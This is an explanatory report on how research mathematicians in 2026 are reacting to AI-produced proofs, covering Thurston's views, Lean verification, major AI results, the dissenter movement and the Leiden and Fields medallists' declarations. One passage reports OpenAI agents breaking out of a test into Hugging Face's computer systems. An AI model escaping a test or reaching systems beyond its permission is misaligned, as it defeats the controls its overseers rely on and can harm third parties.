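# How Mathematicians Are Responding to AI-Assisted Research: Refusing It, Regulating It or Redesigning the Discipline

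## How mathematics worked before 2026, and what AI changed

Research mathematicians look for new facts about numbers, shapes, equations and more abstract structures, and they establish those facts by proof, a chain of reasoning that rules out every exception. Until recently, only people could find the proofs that other mathematicians cared about, and computers at most did long calculations along the way. In 2026 AI systems began proving major open problems, some of them famous. The profession divided over whether to use these systems, under what rules, and what mathematicians are for once a machine can do the work that used to earn them their reputations. Much of the disagreement depends on working habits that outsiders rarely see.

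### Problems, papers and students

Mathematical research starts with choosing a question. Many questions take the form of a conjecture, a statement that people believe or suspect is true but have not proved. A proof turns the conjecture into a theorem, and a single counterexample disproves it. Choosing well takes judgement, because an easy question may interest nobody and a hopeless one can take up a decade of work.

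A mathematician who has found a proof writes it up and posts it as a preprint, a paper made public before experts review it. Most preprints go on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen submissions but do not check proofs. The mathematician also submits the paper to a journal, where an editor asks one or more experts to review it. This work, called refereeing or peer review, is unpaid and usually anonymous, and it often takes many months. Meanwhile, colleagues read the preprint and build on it, so the people most interested in a result have often judged it before the editor accepts or rejects the paper.

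Doctoral students learn to do research by apprenticeship. A supervisor suggests a problem that is new but within reach, and the student spends several years on it while picking up what the field takes for granted. The American geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), recalled arriving at Berkeley as a graduate student without really knowing what a proof was. He learned from seminars and other students which facts he could quote without proving them. Some of these facts had no written source, and everybody in the field knew that some published theorems were false. He concluded that the knowledge was held by the people working on a topic and supported by the papers.

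Universities still need a way to compare the people they might hire, and new theorems provide a good one. A proof is right or wrong, the date on the preprint shows who was first (mathematicians call this priority), and failed attempts by good mathematicians give a fair idea of how hard the problem was. People could also safely assume, without having to say so, that whoever proved a hard theorem had understood something others did not. Jobs, promotions, invitations and prizes came to depend on which results a person had proved first, an arrangement the mathematician David Bessis calls the theorem economy.

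The attachment goes beyond salary. Henry Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist, spent a couple of years of graduate school on a problem called quantum parallel repetition, and the resulting work is among his proudest. When an OpenAI model settled the general question in August 2026, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, described "a complicated mix of feelings". Rivera (2026), in *On the impact of AI on the mathematical practice*, distinguishes mathematics as a profession, which runs on publication, recognition and competition, from mathematics as a vocation, the practice of understanding structure for its own sake. He expects AI to disrupt the profession but the vocation to survive. A reader replied that attaching one's name to a result is one of the reasons people do mathematics, so losing that might destroy the vocation too. Rivera answered that the name matters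 mainly in the professional setting. Yuen's mixed feelings suggest that the profession and the vocation are hard to separate in practice.

### Thurston's argument

*Mathematical Illustration* (Harriss and Stange, 2026) points out that people often forget Thurston wrote his essay in self-defence. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published an article warning against speculative mathematics, and used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. They complained that he had announced a grand insight but never fully published the proof, leaving a roadblock for everyone else.

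Thurston preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because asking how they prove theorems already assumes that progress consists of theorems. In the popular picture, mathematicians start from definitions and axioms and look for deductive paths to given statements. Thurston objected that this picture cannot even explain where the questions come from. His test case was the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colours suffice for any flat map, which relied on a massive computer calculation. The proof caused a controversy, and Thurston thought it had little to do with doubts about correctness, since people knew the theorem was true and still wanted to understand it.

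He used "understanding" to mean having several mental models of a concept and moving between them as needed. Someone who knows calculus, for example, can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed, a best straight-line approximation or a statement about limits. Specialists who share such models can explain the idea of a new proof to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and a written version runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes a colleague hours or days to read.

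Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations (roughly, ways of slicing a space into layers) and wrote them up in the usual forbidding style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. Colleagues told students that Thurston was "cleaning it out", though by his account plenty of good questions remained. He blamed papers that newcomers could not learn from and a shortage of theorems for others to get credit for. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed explanatory notes to about 1,200 people, taught the background, and held back proofs he could have published, and the field grew. This is one person's account of two subjects, so the evidence is thin, but the foliations story is a useful precedent for what a sudden supply of hard, poorly explained results can do to a field.

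Thurston concluded that the profession should credit a much broader range of work. He compared mathematics to football, where a team scores one or two goals in a match and nobody thinks the players who didn't score wasted their time. He said he did not want a lower standard of proof.

Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they called Thurston a mathematician of extraordinary power but warned him to be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, make a related complaint about his readers, who have cited his essay hundreds of times although equally distinguished mathematicians who work with digital tools describe a very different practice. Avigad (2026) still opens *Mathematical Understanding* with a passage from the essay, and Srivastava (2026), in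 *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, uses it to argue that mathematicians will stay relevant after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. All sides of the present argument can cite Thurston in support, partly because he also welcomed computers. He called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, but in the same passage predicted that software for writing them would become part of a mathematician's normal working environment.

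### Formal proof and Lean

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check is so long that people leave it to a computer. Lean, the system that mathematicians use most, is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives its library of verified mathematics, Mathlib, as his main reason for choosing it.

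A very small Lean proof looks like this:

`theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. Here the proof is a single word, which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they match. If the 4 were a 5, Lean would reject the file. But a file could define "prime" as "a number with no divisors except 1 and itself" and then prove that 1 is prime. Lean would accept this, correctly, because the statement is true under that definition. Mathematicians exclude 1 from the primes, so the theorem does not mean what a reader would assume, and someone has to read the definitions to notice. The pseudonymous Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny files to show the problem. Three of them passed every automated check but misled anyone who looked only at the headline.

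The same gap appears in serious work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, explained in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why readers should test such code before trusting it. Of the 290 results with Lean code, he counted about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem, in a passage reposted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a problem open since 1960, the code proved a corollary but not the main result.

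### What happened in 2026

At the start of 2026, before AI produced its large results, most mathematicians who used it saw it as a helper. Several models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in February 2026 models solved over half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge. Nobody interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* thought that AI would replace mathematicians.

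- On 20 May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow barely faster than $n$. As OpenAI (2026) reported, the model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 will do.
- On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map must be reversible by another polynomial map if a certain quantity, its Jacobian determinant, is a nonzero constant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credit the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere, yet Cook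 (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives two different points that land on the same spot, so nobody can run the map backwards. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions.
- On 1 August OpenAI released ten results, among them the first known non-sofic group, which settled whether finite shufflings can approximate every group (a group being an abstract system of symmetries). The question goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its model produced the arguments and that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.
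- On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down: a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents this as a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof drew heavily on human work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and a dispute over credit with a rival team began the same day.
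- On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It follows that for a whole family of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation method is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it unless a great many other apparently hard problems are easy too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted the next day that almost nobody had yet understood any of the 372 results in the release.
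- On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line and so limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which no person has read through. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. They confirmed that the formal statement is the right one and that the code compiles, matched the theorem to the statement with two independent tools, and ran several separate proof checkers.

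Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to roughly measure the change. From 2015 to 2025, about three famous problems were solved each year, none with AI. In 2026 she counted 13, all solved with AI, though three had not yet appeared on the list.

These results broke the assumption behind the old measure of a career, that a correct proof of a hard theorem shows that somebody understands it. Srivastava illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine had produced a correct but impenetrable proof in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true. But the human proof is valuable for its work on modularity, a body of ideas that now organises much of number theory, and that work would still have been left to do.

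Mathematicians have responded to AI in four broad ways. Some, the AI dissenters, believe the profession should not use AI to prove new theorems and should resist the companies that build it. Others accept AI under rules that mathematicians write themselves. Many of them look to the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement that, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, asks researchers to disclose their tools, take responsibility for correctness and keep authorship human. A third group wants to rebuild the profession so that it rewards understanding and explanation more than new theorems. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, has called for an overhaul of the discipline's culture by the end of the year. The fourth group puts the growth of knowledge first and would use the strongest systems available, whatever the effect on existing careers.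 The groups overlap, and a mathematician can sign the Declaration while wanting much deeper reform.

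## The case for refusing AI in mathematical research

The AI dissenters get their name and their fullest argument from a 24-year-old doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who signs her essays Tasmin. In August 2026 she woke to a text from a friend saying that an OpenAI model had found a non-sofic group. She had known the problem since she was an undergraduate, and in March she had gone to a conference on sofic groups and a closely related question. "This ruined my morning," she wrote that day. Her essay *Mathematicians need to act* told her colleagues to stop working with AI companies. Later that month, *The AI dissenter viewpoint* set out the argument more carefully and went through the objections to it.

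### What the dissenters ask

Tasmin asks mathematicians to stop collaborating with the companies that build AI, and to observe a moratorium on using AI to prove new theorems until the profession agrees on its norms. The moratorium covers little else. She regards learning established mathematics from an AI as a morally grey area, and she asks people who do use AI to keep to tasks that don't compete directly with other mathematicians.

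The ban on collaboration is broader, covering jobs, internships, unpaid checking of proofs, free or discounted subscriptions, and partnerships in which a company pays well for a share of a project's prestige. In the second essay she adds helping companies to benchmark their models, because she thinks even a sober assessment of what the models can't do adds to the publicity. She makes an exception for work on AI safety, though she doubts that the safety teams inside OpenAI and Anthropic do good on balance.

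Tasmin's position hardened between the two essays. In the first, she imagined a field that has spent 80 years on a famous conjecture and decides to attack it with AI because 60% of its mathematicians want to. She saw nothing wrong with this and compared it to astronomers pooling their money for a telescope. She objected to companies making the choice for mathematicians. By the second essay, she no longer thought a vote would make such a project ethical. A reader can therefore accept the first essay's demand for collective control and still reject the second essay.

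### Understanding, labour and complicity

Tasmin starts from Thurston's view that the goal of mathematics is human understanding, and argues that this understanding depends on a community. People understand a piece of mathematics best when they have worked it out themselves. They read other people's proofs largely because they hope to write their own, and they put up with insecure jobs because they believe they add something to the subject. If machines prove the new theorems, these motives weaken, and fewer people learn enough to follow current research. She expects this to happen even if the remaining mathematicians devote themselves to digestion, the work of turning a correct but hard-to-follow proof into ideas that people can reuse.

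She compares mathematics to a living language. People spend years listening to a language because they expect to speak it one day. If machines did all the speaking, mathematics would become like Latin or Ancient Greek, which a few scholars read but hardly anyone writes in, and "people don't learn dead languages very well".

Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, thinks the loss begins with writing. He asks readers whether they know best the papers they have refereed, their rough sketches or the work they wrote up themselves. For him, a paper certifies that its author completely understood something. His main example of how AI breaks the link between a paper and its author's understanding is an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao. Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper on matroids, a topic in combinatorics. The three gave the problem to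 an AI system called Danus, which by their account wrote a proof equivalent to Cheng's without access to his work.

Weinreich also doubts that humans will keep doing the digestion. Tao published a digestion of the Jacobian counterexample to help people see where it came from, and disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI. Weinreich compares a mathematician who does this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would say that the win meant anything.

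AI also makes it riskier to talk about unfinished work. Tasmin describes a project of her own that combines a known technique with an observation from older theory. If she explained the idea to another mathematician, that person would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write it up, and most people would think it in poor taste to try. She estimates that the same job might cost $200 with one of the most capable AI models. Someone with a good prompt can now accidentally scoop other mathematicians, which means publishing a result they are known to be working on before they can finish it. She admits that she cannot state a moral theory under which winning such a race is wrong only if the winner used AI, but she still wants people to avoid using AI this way while the norms are unsettled.

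Most of this is prediction. The evidence that people will leave mathematics comes from Tasmin, who says that doctoral students her age overwhelmingly tell her they will go if conditions get worse, and that she will too. Thurston's account of foliations also supports the prediction, since people left that subject once they believed he was finishing it. But people who say they will leave may not, and as of August nobody had measured whether mathematicians were understanding less.

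The argument about labour is stronger. Companies trained their models on papers and textbooks that mathematicians had written on the understanding that their work would belong to everyone. Tasmin argues that the companies then announce theorems to impress investors, while the same models threaten the jobs of the people who wrote the training material. Tasmin also noted that the non-sofic group proof relied heavily on work by Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, and that press coverage tended to play this down.

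Weinreich lists several good commercial reasons for companies to choose mathematics: the work can be done without a body, the public thinks of it as the hardest thing people do, and a theorem has no immediate market value, so a company gives up no profit by sharing it. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) quotes Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, who described the sales pitch as a claim that a company that has solved the hardest thing ever can solve everything. Weinreich finds the same commercial interest in the First Proof challenge, which mathematicians set up as a neutral test of AI-generated proofs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it, and their donations went towards research grants for the referees who judged their products.

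Still, someone who accepts all of this has a reason to bargain. Mathematicians could demand payment, proper attribution or a say in how companies use their work, and direct payment is one of Tasmin's own suggestions. If the companies agreed, the complaint about labour would lose most of its force and would not rule out using the models.

Her ethical argument rules out a deal of that kind. Thousands of people are trying to build systems that outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, and Tasmin asks whether anyone should. Scientists could make fast progress by engineering super-contagious pathogens, but they hold back because success would be a disaster. She puts AI research in the same class and wants a global pause. She then argues that proving a theorem with a company's model helps that company by raising its market value and public standing, and that more important theorems help it more.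 On this argument, mathematicians should stop using such models, even if one could settle the conjecture they care about most.

Weinreich points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He observes that companies run very large groups of unsupervised agents in two areas, cybersecurity and research mathematics, and he suspects that every such experiment is unsafe, including the ones that only look for proofs. He and Tasmin both call AI the Manhattan Project of our time, and Weinreich expects that if an AI disaster happens, the public will judge mathematicians by who paid them.

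### Is anyone obliged to use AI?

An obvious moral objection to refusing AI is that mathematicians may owe it to everyone else to use it if it speeds up discovery. Tasmin answers this with a test from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, who compares three workers.

- A doctor has an AI tool that would let her diagnose twice as many patients in a day, and get the diagnosis right 50% more often.
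- An office worker, paid by the hour for work that is not a matter of life and death, could produce twice as much value with the same effort.
- An artist with a commission for an organisation's website could finish in a day what used to take a week.

Goh thinks the doctor would be wrong to refuse, and Tasmin agrees. The cases of the office worker and the artist are much less clear, and she places most mathematicians with them, because pure mathematics rarely affects anyone except other mathematicians. She allows for exceptions, such as a theorist whose work on error-correcting codes makes it easier to build quantum computers. Duminil-Copin (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Care for a little more AI?*. He says it is absurd to deny that AI will help with problems that have urgent applications, but he thinks it legitimate to ask whether the rest of mathematics needs AI-generated proofs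 to spread rapidly.

One difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict which theorems will be useful. Number theorists worked for centuries with no practical use in view before cryptographers built on their results. Even so, a mathematician whose result might be useful in 50 years is under much less pressure than a doctor with a waiting room full of patients.

Goh's test establishes only that most mathematicians *may* refuse to use AI. Tasmin's first essay went no further, and added that mathematicians who want to use AI may do so. Arguing that it is wrong to use AI requires another reason, which she found in what AI companies are trying to build.

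### What the dissenters concede

Tasmin lists seven objections to her view and rejects some outright. When people say that AI can only solve problems and will never build theories or explain things well, she asks what they will do when it can. Events since August have strengthened that reply. When people compare AI to a calculator that frees mathematicians for higher-level thinking, she answers that deep understanding also depends on low-level details, and that AI can do far more than a calculator.

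Others say that taxpayers pay for theorems and deserve as many as possible. She calls this a terrible argument, because the public benefits mostly from mathematicians teaching calculus, training graduate students and explaining the subject. This is a good reason to pay mathematicians, but they could do all this and still use AI in their research. She also rejects the argument that theorems are harmless because most have no market value. Her objections concern how producing them with AI affects the profession and benefits the companies.

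She has more sympathy for the suggestion that machines should find the proofs while people digest and teach them. She supports rewarding that work and thinks doing so would also discourage people from flooding the subject with careless AI-generated papers. She would also limit how many papers a person may publish each year. But if machines find the proofs, original research becomes a marginal part of a mathematician's career, which she calls an enormous loss. The arrangement also leaves mathematicians helping AI companies every time a model proves something big.

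Tasmin says that by far the strongest objection is that a ban would itself hold back human understanding. Allison reports a small example. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, gave Anthropic's Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found a solution within 30 minutes. He was relieved that he no longer had to go down a dead end, but also disconcerted. Under the moratorium, he would still be stuck. Tasmin first replies that if people lose interest in mathematics, nobody will benefit from faster progress. She then says it is more honest to concede the point, and that mathematicians have compelling reasons to refrain from using AI anyway.

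She also concedes that a ban is unlikely to hold. People can lie about using AI, those who abstain will lose out to those who don't, and some countries may ignore what the others agree to. She answers that an act can be right even when it is hard to get people to do it. Weinreich is more hopeful. He objects to the assumption that mathematicians must adopt AI to stay current, and points out that they run their own journals and hiring committees and so control many of their own incentives.

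After these concessions, the conclusion depends on the ethical argument. A moratorium that most people break would not preserve the community that Tasmin wants to protect or give mathematicians much bargaining power over the companies, and the few who kept to it would bear all the disadvantages. So once a ban looks unlikely to hold, her arguments about understanding and labour no longer give any individual a reason to abstain. Only the ethical argument still does, because it is wrong to help a dangerous project even if everyone else is helping. That argument would also still apply after the moratorium she asks for, because an agreement on professional norms would settle who deserves credit for an AI-assisted proof but would not change the companies' aims.

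People who share her low opinion of the industry can still reject that argument, and several have. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman is as worried as she is that AI could destroy humanity. He received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July, and Allison reports that within hours he announced he was joining OpenAI's safety team. One mathematics professor called this "a dick move". Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, accuses the big American AI companies of trying to privatise all scientific inquiry, yet he welcomes the tool itself, which lets a mathematician converse with the entire literature. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, writes about AI with as much grief as any dissenter, but sees no way back and suggests that mathematics departments run their own models, independent of commercial ones. A theorem proved on such a model would do little or nothing for the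 companies, so the ethical argument would hardly apply to it.

It is also unclear how much ordinary users help the companies. Most of 2026's famous results came from the companies' own staff using their own models, and a mathematician who asks a chatbot for a lemma adds very little to that. The companies have more trouble supplying independent approval. Tasmin wrote in August that they need mathematicians to validate their proofs and lend them prestige. The Lean and Mathlib volunteers who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were doing the kind of unpaid checking that she wants people to withhold. But mathematicians also wanted to know whether the proof was right, so they too would lose out if the checking were withheld. This suggests that her case against collaboration is stronger than her case against private use.

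A reader who rejects the ethical argument altogether can still accept the essays' concerns about understanding and labour. The concerns about understanding are reasons to reward explanation and have people keep doing some original research, and those about labour are a reason for collective bargaining. A short pause while the profession agrees on its rules would also make sense if enough people joined. But such a reader has no grounds for condemning a mathematician who proves a theorem with AI, says so and explains it well.

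### Abstaining alone and refusing together

Some mathematicians avoid AI without asking anyone else to. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care. He does not want AI to educate his children, and he likewise thinks about his ideas without it and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. His statement appears in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article about the Leiden Declaration republished by Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. In it he praises the Declaration, which does not ask for a ban. Scholze needs no one's agreement to work this way, so objections about enforcement do not apply, and his choice would make sense even if AI companies were harmless. It is also easier for him than for a student who needs a job.

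Mathematicians who abstain from AI have been nicknamed "AI vegans". Weinreich suggested that people define identities such as "AI vegetarian" and "AI vegan" so that collaborators would know what to expect. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) devote a section to AI-vegan mathematicians and say they respect their choice. But they see abstention as a choice for individuals, because they believe that nobody could practise mathematics in the old way even if AI stopped improving today, and that "there is no button to opt out". By November, the term had appeared in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026), which describes the opportunities discussed at an MIT panel as open to mathematicians "whether they embrace machines or remain 'AI vegans'".

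Tasmin worries that people with ethical objections to AI will lose jobs to people without them. To prevent this, Weinreich proposes that every mathematics department set up a committee on AI, reserve some posts for mathematicians who don't use it, and give AI-free papers more weight in decisions about tenure (a permanent job). He also wants departments to restrict AI in student work and spend more on talks, seminars and conferences. His aim is for human mathematicians to "at least persist as a minority".

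These proposals are more practical than a ban because one department can adopt them without waiting for the rest. Their weakness is that a hiring committee cannot tell whether a candidate got the key idea from a machine, and reserved posts would give candidates a new reason to lie about it. A long conversation at a blackboard could show whether the candidate understands the work, but not where the idea came from.

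Weinreich's call for like-minded colleagues drew about 150 emails in six weeks. These led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 mathematicians launched on 9 September, the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Membership is free and open to anyone. In its founding announcement, the association asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish text generated by AI models (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Members may also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work.

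The two compulsory promises are weaker than the moratorium. A member could ask an AI for a proof and write it up in her own words without breaking either promise. Only the optional promise comes close to what Tasmin asks for. According to *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, the association had 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654 had made that promise. So about a third of the people who joined an organisation created to resist AI companies did not promise to give up AI in their own research. The article also notes that membership is a public signature and binds no journal or university. Milder criticism attracts far more people. Twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement in September describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, and Weinreich reports that 8,000 people had endorsed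 it by the end of the month.

The dissenters have also opposed particular events, such as a Mathathon that Caltech students had planned to start on 30 October. Participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting AI models, using $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected that participants would produce results in a hurry and leave other mathematicians to check them, unpaid, for weeks or months, while the companies took the credit. LAist covered the dispute in *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The dispute seems to have ended less bitterly than it began, since *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran a headline on 22 October saying that early adopters and critics had found common ground.

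The closest thing to a boycott came after OpenAI published more than 700 files on 6 October, although a group of leading mathematicians who advise AI companies had asked the companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. The next day, the communications group of the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (*Statements*, 2026). Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI is funding a programme at the Simons Foundation, a large private supporter of mathematics. Tasmin's advice to refuse all gifts and partnerships seems to rule out that money. The association's founding announcement mentions only working for the companies, so its members may have to decide for themselves whether to accept such funding.

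## The case for using AI under rules set by mathematicians

A moratorium does little unless nearly everyone joins it, but rules for using AI can do some good even when many people ignore them. A mathematician who explains which parts of her proof came from a model helps her readers whether or not her rivals do the same. Several groups of mathematicians who share many of the dissenters' worries have therefore tried to write rules. The most detailed set is the Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers published on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

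### The Leiden Declaration

The idea for the declaration came up in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, quoted in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. It took shape in September 2025 at a workshop in Leiden, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed how automation was affecting mathematics. Portegies then convened a working group of 16, which spent eight months on the 11-page text. One member, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, said he had never seen so much debate over so short a text, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported. The members had very different attitudes to AI. Another member, the Columbia number theorist Michael Harris,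 wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that optimists and pessimists both worry about company publicity, repeated uncritically by the media, giving people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main worldwide organisation of mathematicians, and the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge endorsed the text, according to Oxford Mathematics (2026). More than 1,500 people signed it in the first week, and the count reached 2,616 later in June. It had passed 3,000 by July, when the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers discussed the text on his blog.

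The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) opens with five values that it presents as shared by mathematicians, then names a threat to each.

| What mathematicians value | What threatens it |
| --- | --- |
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces convincing arguments that may be wrong, and formal proofs may not mean what their readers think, so reviewers struggle to keep up |
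| Specific people take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness | Models reuse published work without citing it, and companies have trained some of them on papers in breach of copyright or the spirit of a licence |
| Anyone with the expertise can check an argument, without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Jobs and funding may go to people who use AI, at the expense of those who lack access to it or object to the companies |
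| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper, and play down the human work behind them |
| A community of experts understands the subject and chooses its own questions | Companies favour questions that suit automation, and universities short of money accept partnerships on unequal terms |

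The third pair fits loosely, since the value is openness and the threat is mostly about careers. Portegies gave Scientific American a better example of a threat to openness. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

The working group described AI as it stood in May 2026, and its worry about wrong proofs became outdated fastest. By July, Gowers thought wrong proofs were a smaller problem than they had been at the workshop. He had just used an AI system to translate a complicated paper into Lean without knowing any Lean. OpenAI's October release of 372 results gives his view some support. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs, which they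 consider normal for research at this level. But those were only the errors found by then, when hardly anyone had read the papers.

### What the working group recommends

Eleven of the recommendations are for individual mathematicians. If a mathematician uses a chatbot to prove an intermediate result, the working group asks her to say so in a section of the paper on tools and computing resources. She alone is responsible for whether the argument is correct and the citations are complete, and she should not credit the chatbot as an author. Since models often repeat ideas without their sources, she should search for earlier work herself and say in the paper if she can't trace an idea. To help the referee, she should give precise references and, where feasible, a formal proof. She should also consider whether a smaller or non-commercial model would do, and whether it might be better to get the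 result later than to compromise these values.

Nobody can check most disclosures about AI use, because a chatbot leaves no reliable trace in a finished paper. A disclosure requirement is still useful, since an author who conceals her use of AI then breaks a rule, and the journal has grounds to act if it finds out.

The group also asks mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work. It warns that those who fail to act may become complicit in technologies used for warfare and mass surveillance. Tasmin makes a similar argument, but the group leaves each person to decide what follows from it. The Declaration could be signed by people who refuse to use AI as well as those who openly use it every day.

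The group made eight recommendations to mathematical societies and non-profit funders. It wanted them to lead the writing of rules for publishing and refereeing, which could require a human description of the main arguments in any AI-generated proof. It called for standard licensing agreements that let authors keep their work out of training data, and it wanted societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication. It asked societies and funders to support public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and to provide lawyers for mathematicians who negotiate with companies. It also advised societies to prepare for someone claiming a major result by unconventional means, which happened three months later with Navier–Stokes.

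Governments should strengthen authors' legal protection, consult experts instead of relying on press releases, regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities.

The group asks for the least in its section on companies, explaining that mathematicians have recognised standing in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. It asks that any collaboration with industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy. Ochigame told Scientific American that he considers the call on companies the most crucial part, because mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI development are having their work used for it without their consent.

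The Declaration's main weakness is that its most precise rules are for individual mathematicians and their societies, while company staff using in-house models produced most of 2026's famous results.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

By September the companies had become the main concern. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement set off a dispute over credit, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They included Deligne, Scholze, Viazovska and Kontsevich. Tao (2026) posted the full text and said it had grown out of a week of discussions. He regretted that there had been no time to consult as the Leiden group had.

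Tao's signature attracted attention. He had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In the week of the declaration, he wrote on his blog that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society" (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

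The medallists say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that nobody used to be able to solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign that someone had found some. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until ideally a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now use the same problems as benchmarks, and a model can solve one without anybody learning anything, much as a student who has seen the answers can pass an exam. The medallists fear that producing such answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They add that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate what is new or cite earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism.

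They ask for little in return. They end by saying that mathematicians, the companies and society must address these issues urgently. They call the race to solve benchmark problems detrimental but never ask anyone to stop it. They do not specify what a company should publish with a proof or who should pay for the work of understanding it. They accept that the profession will need to adapt, without saying how.

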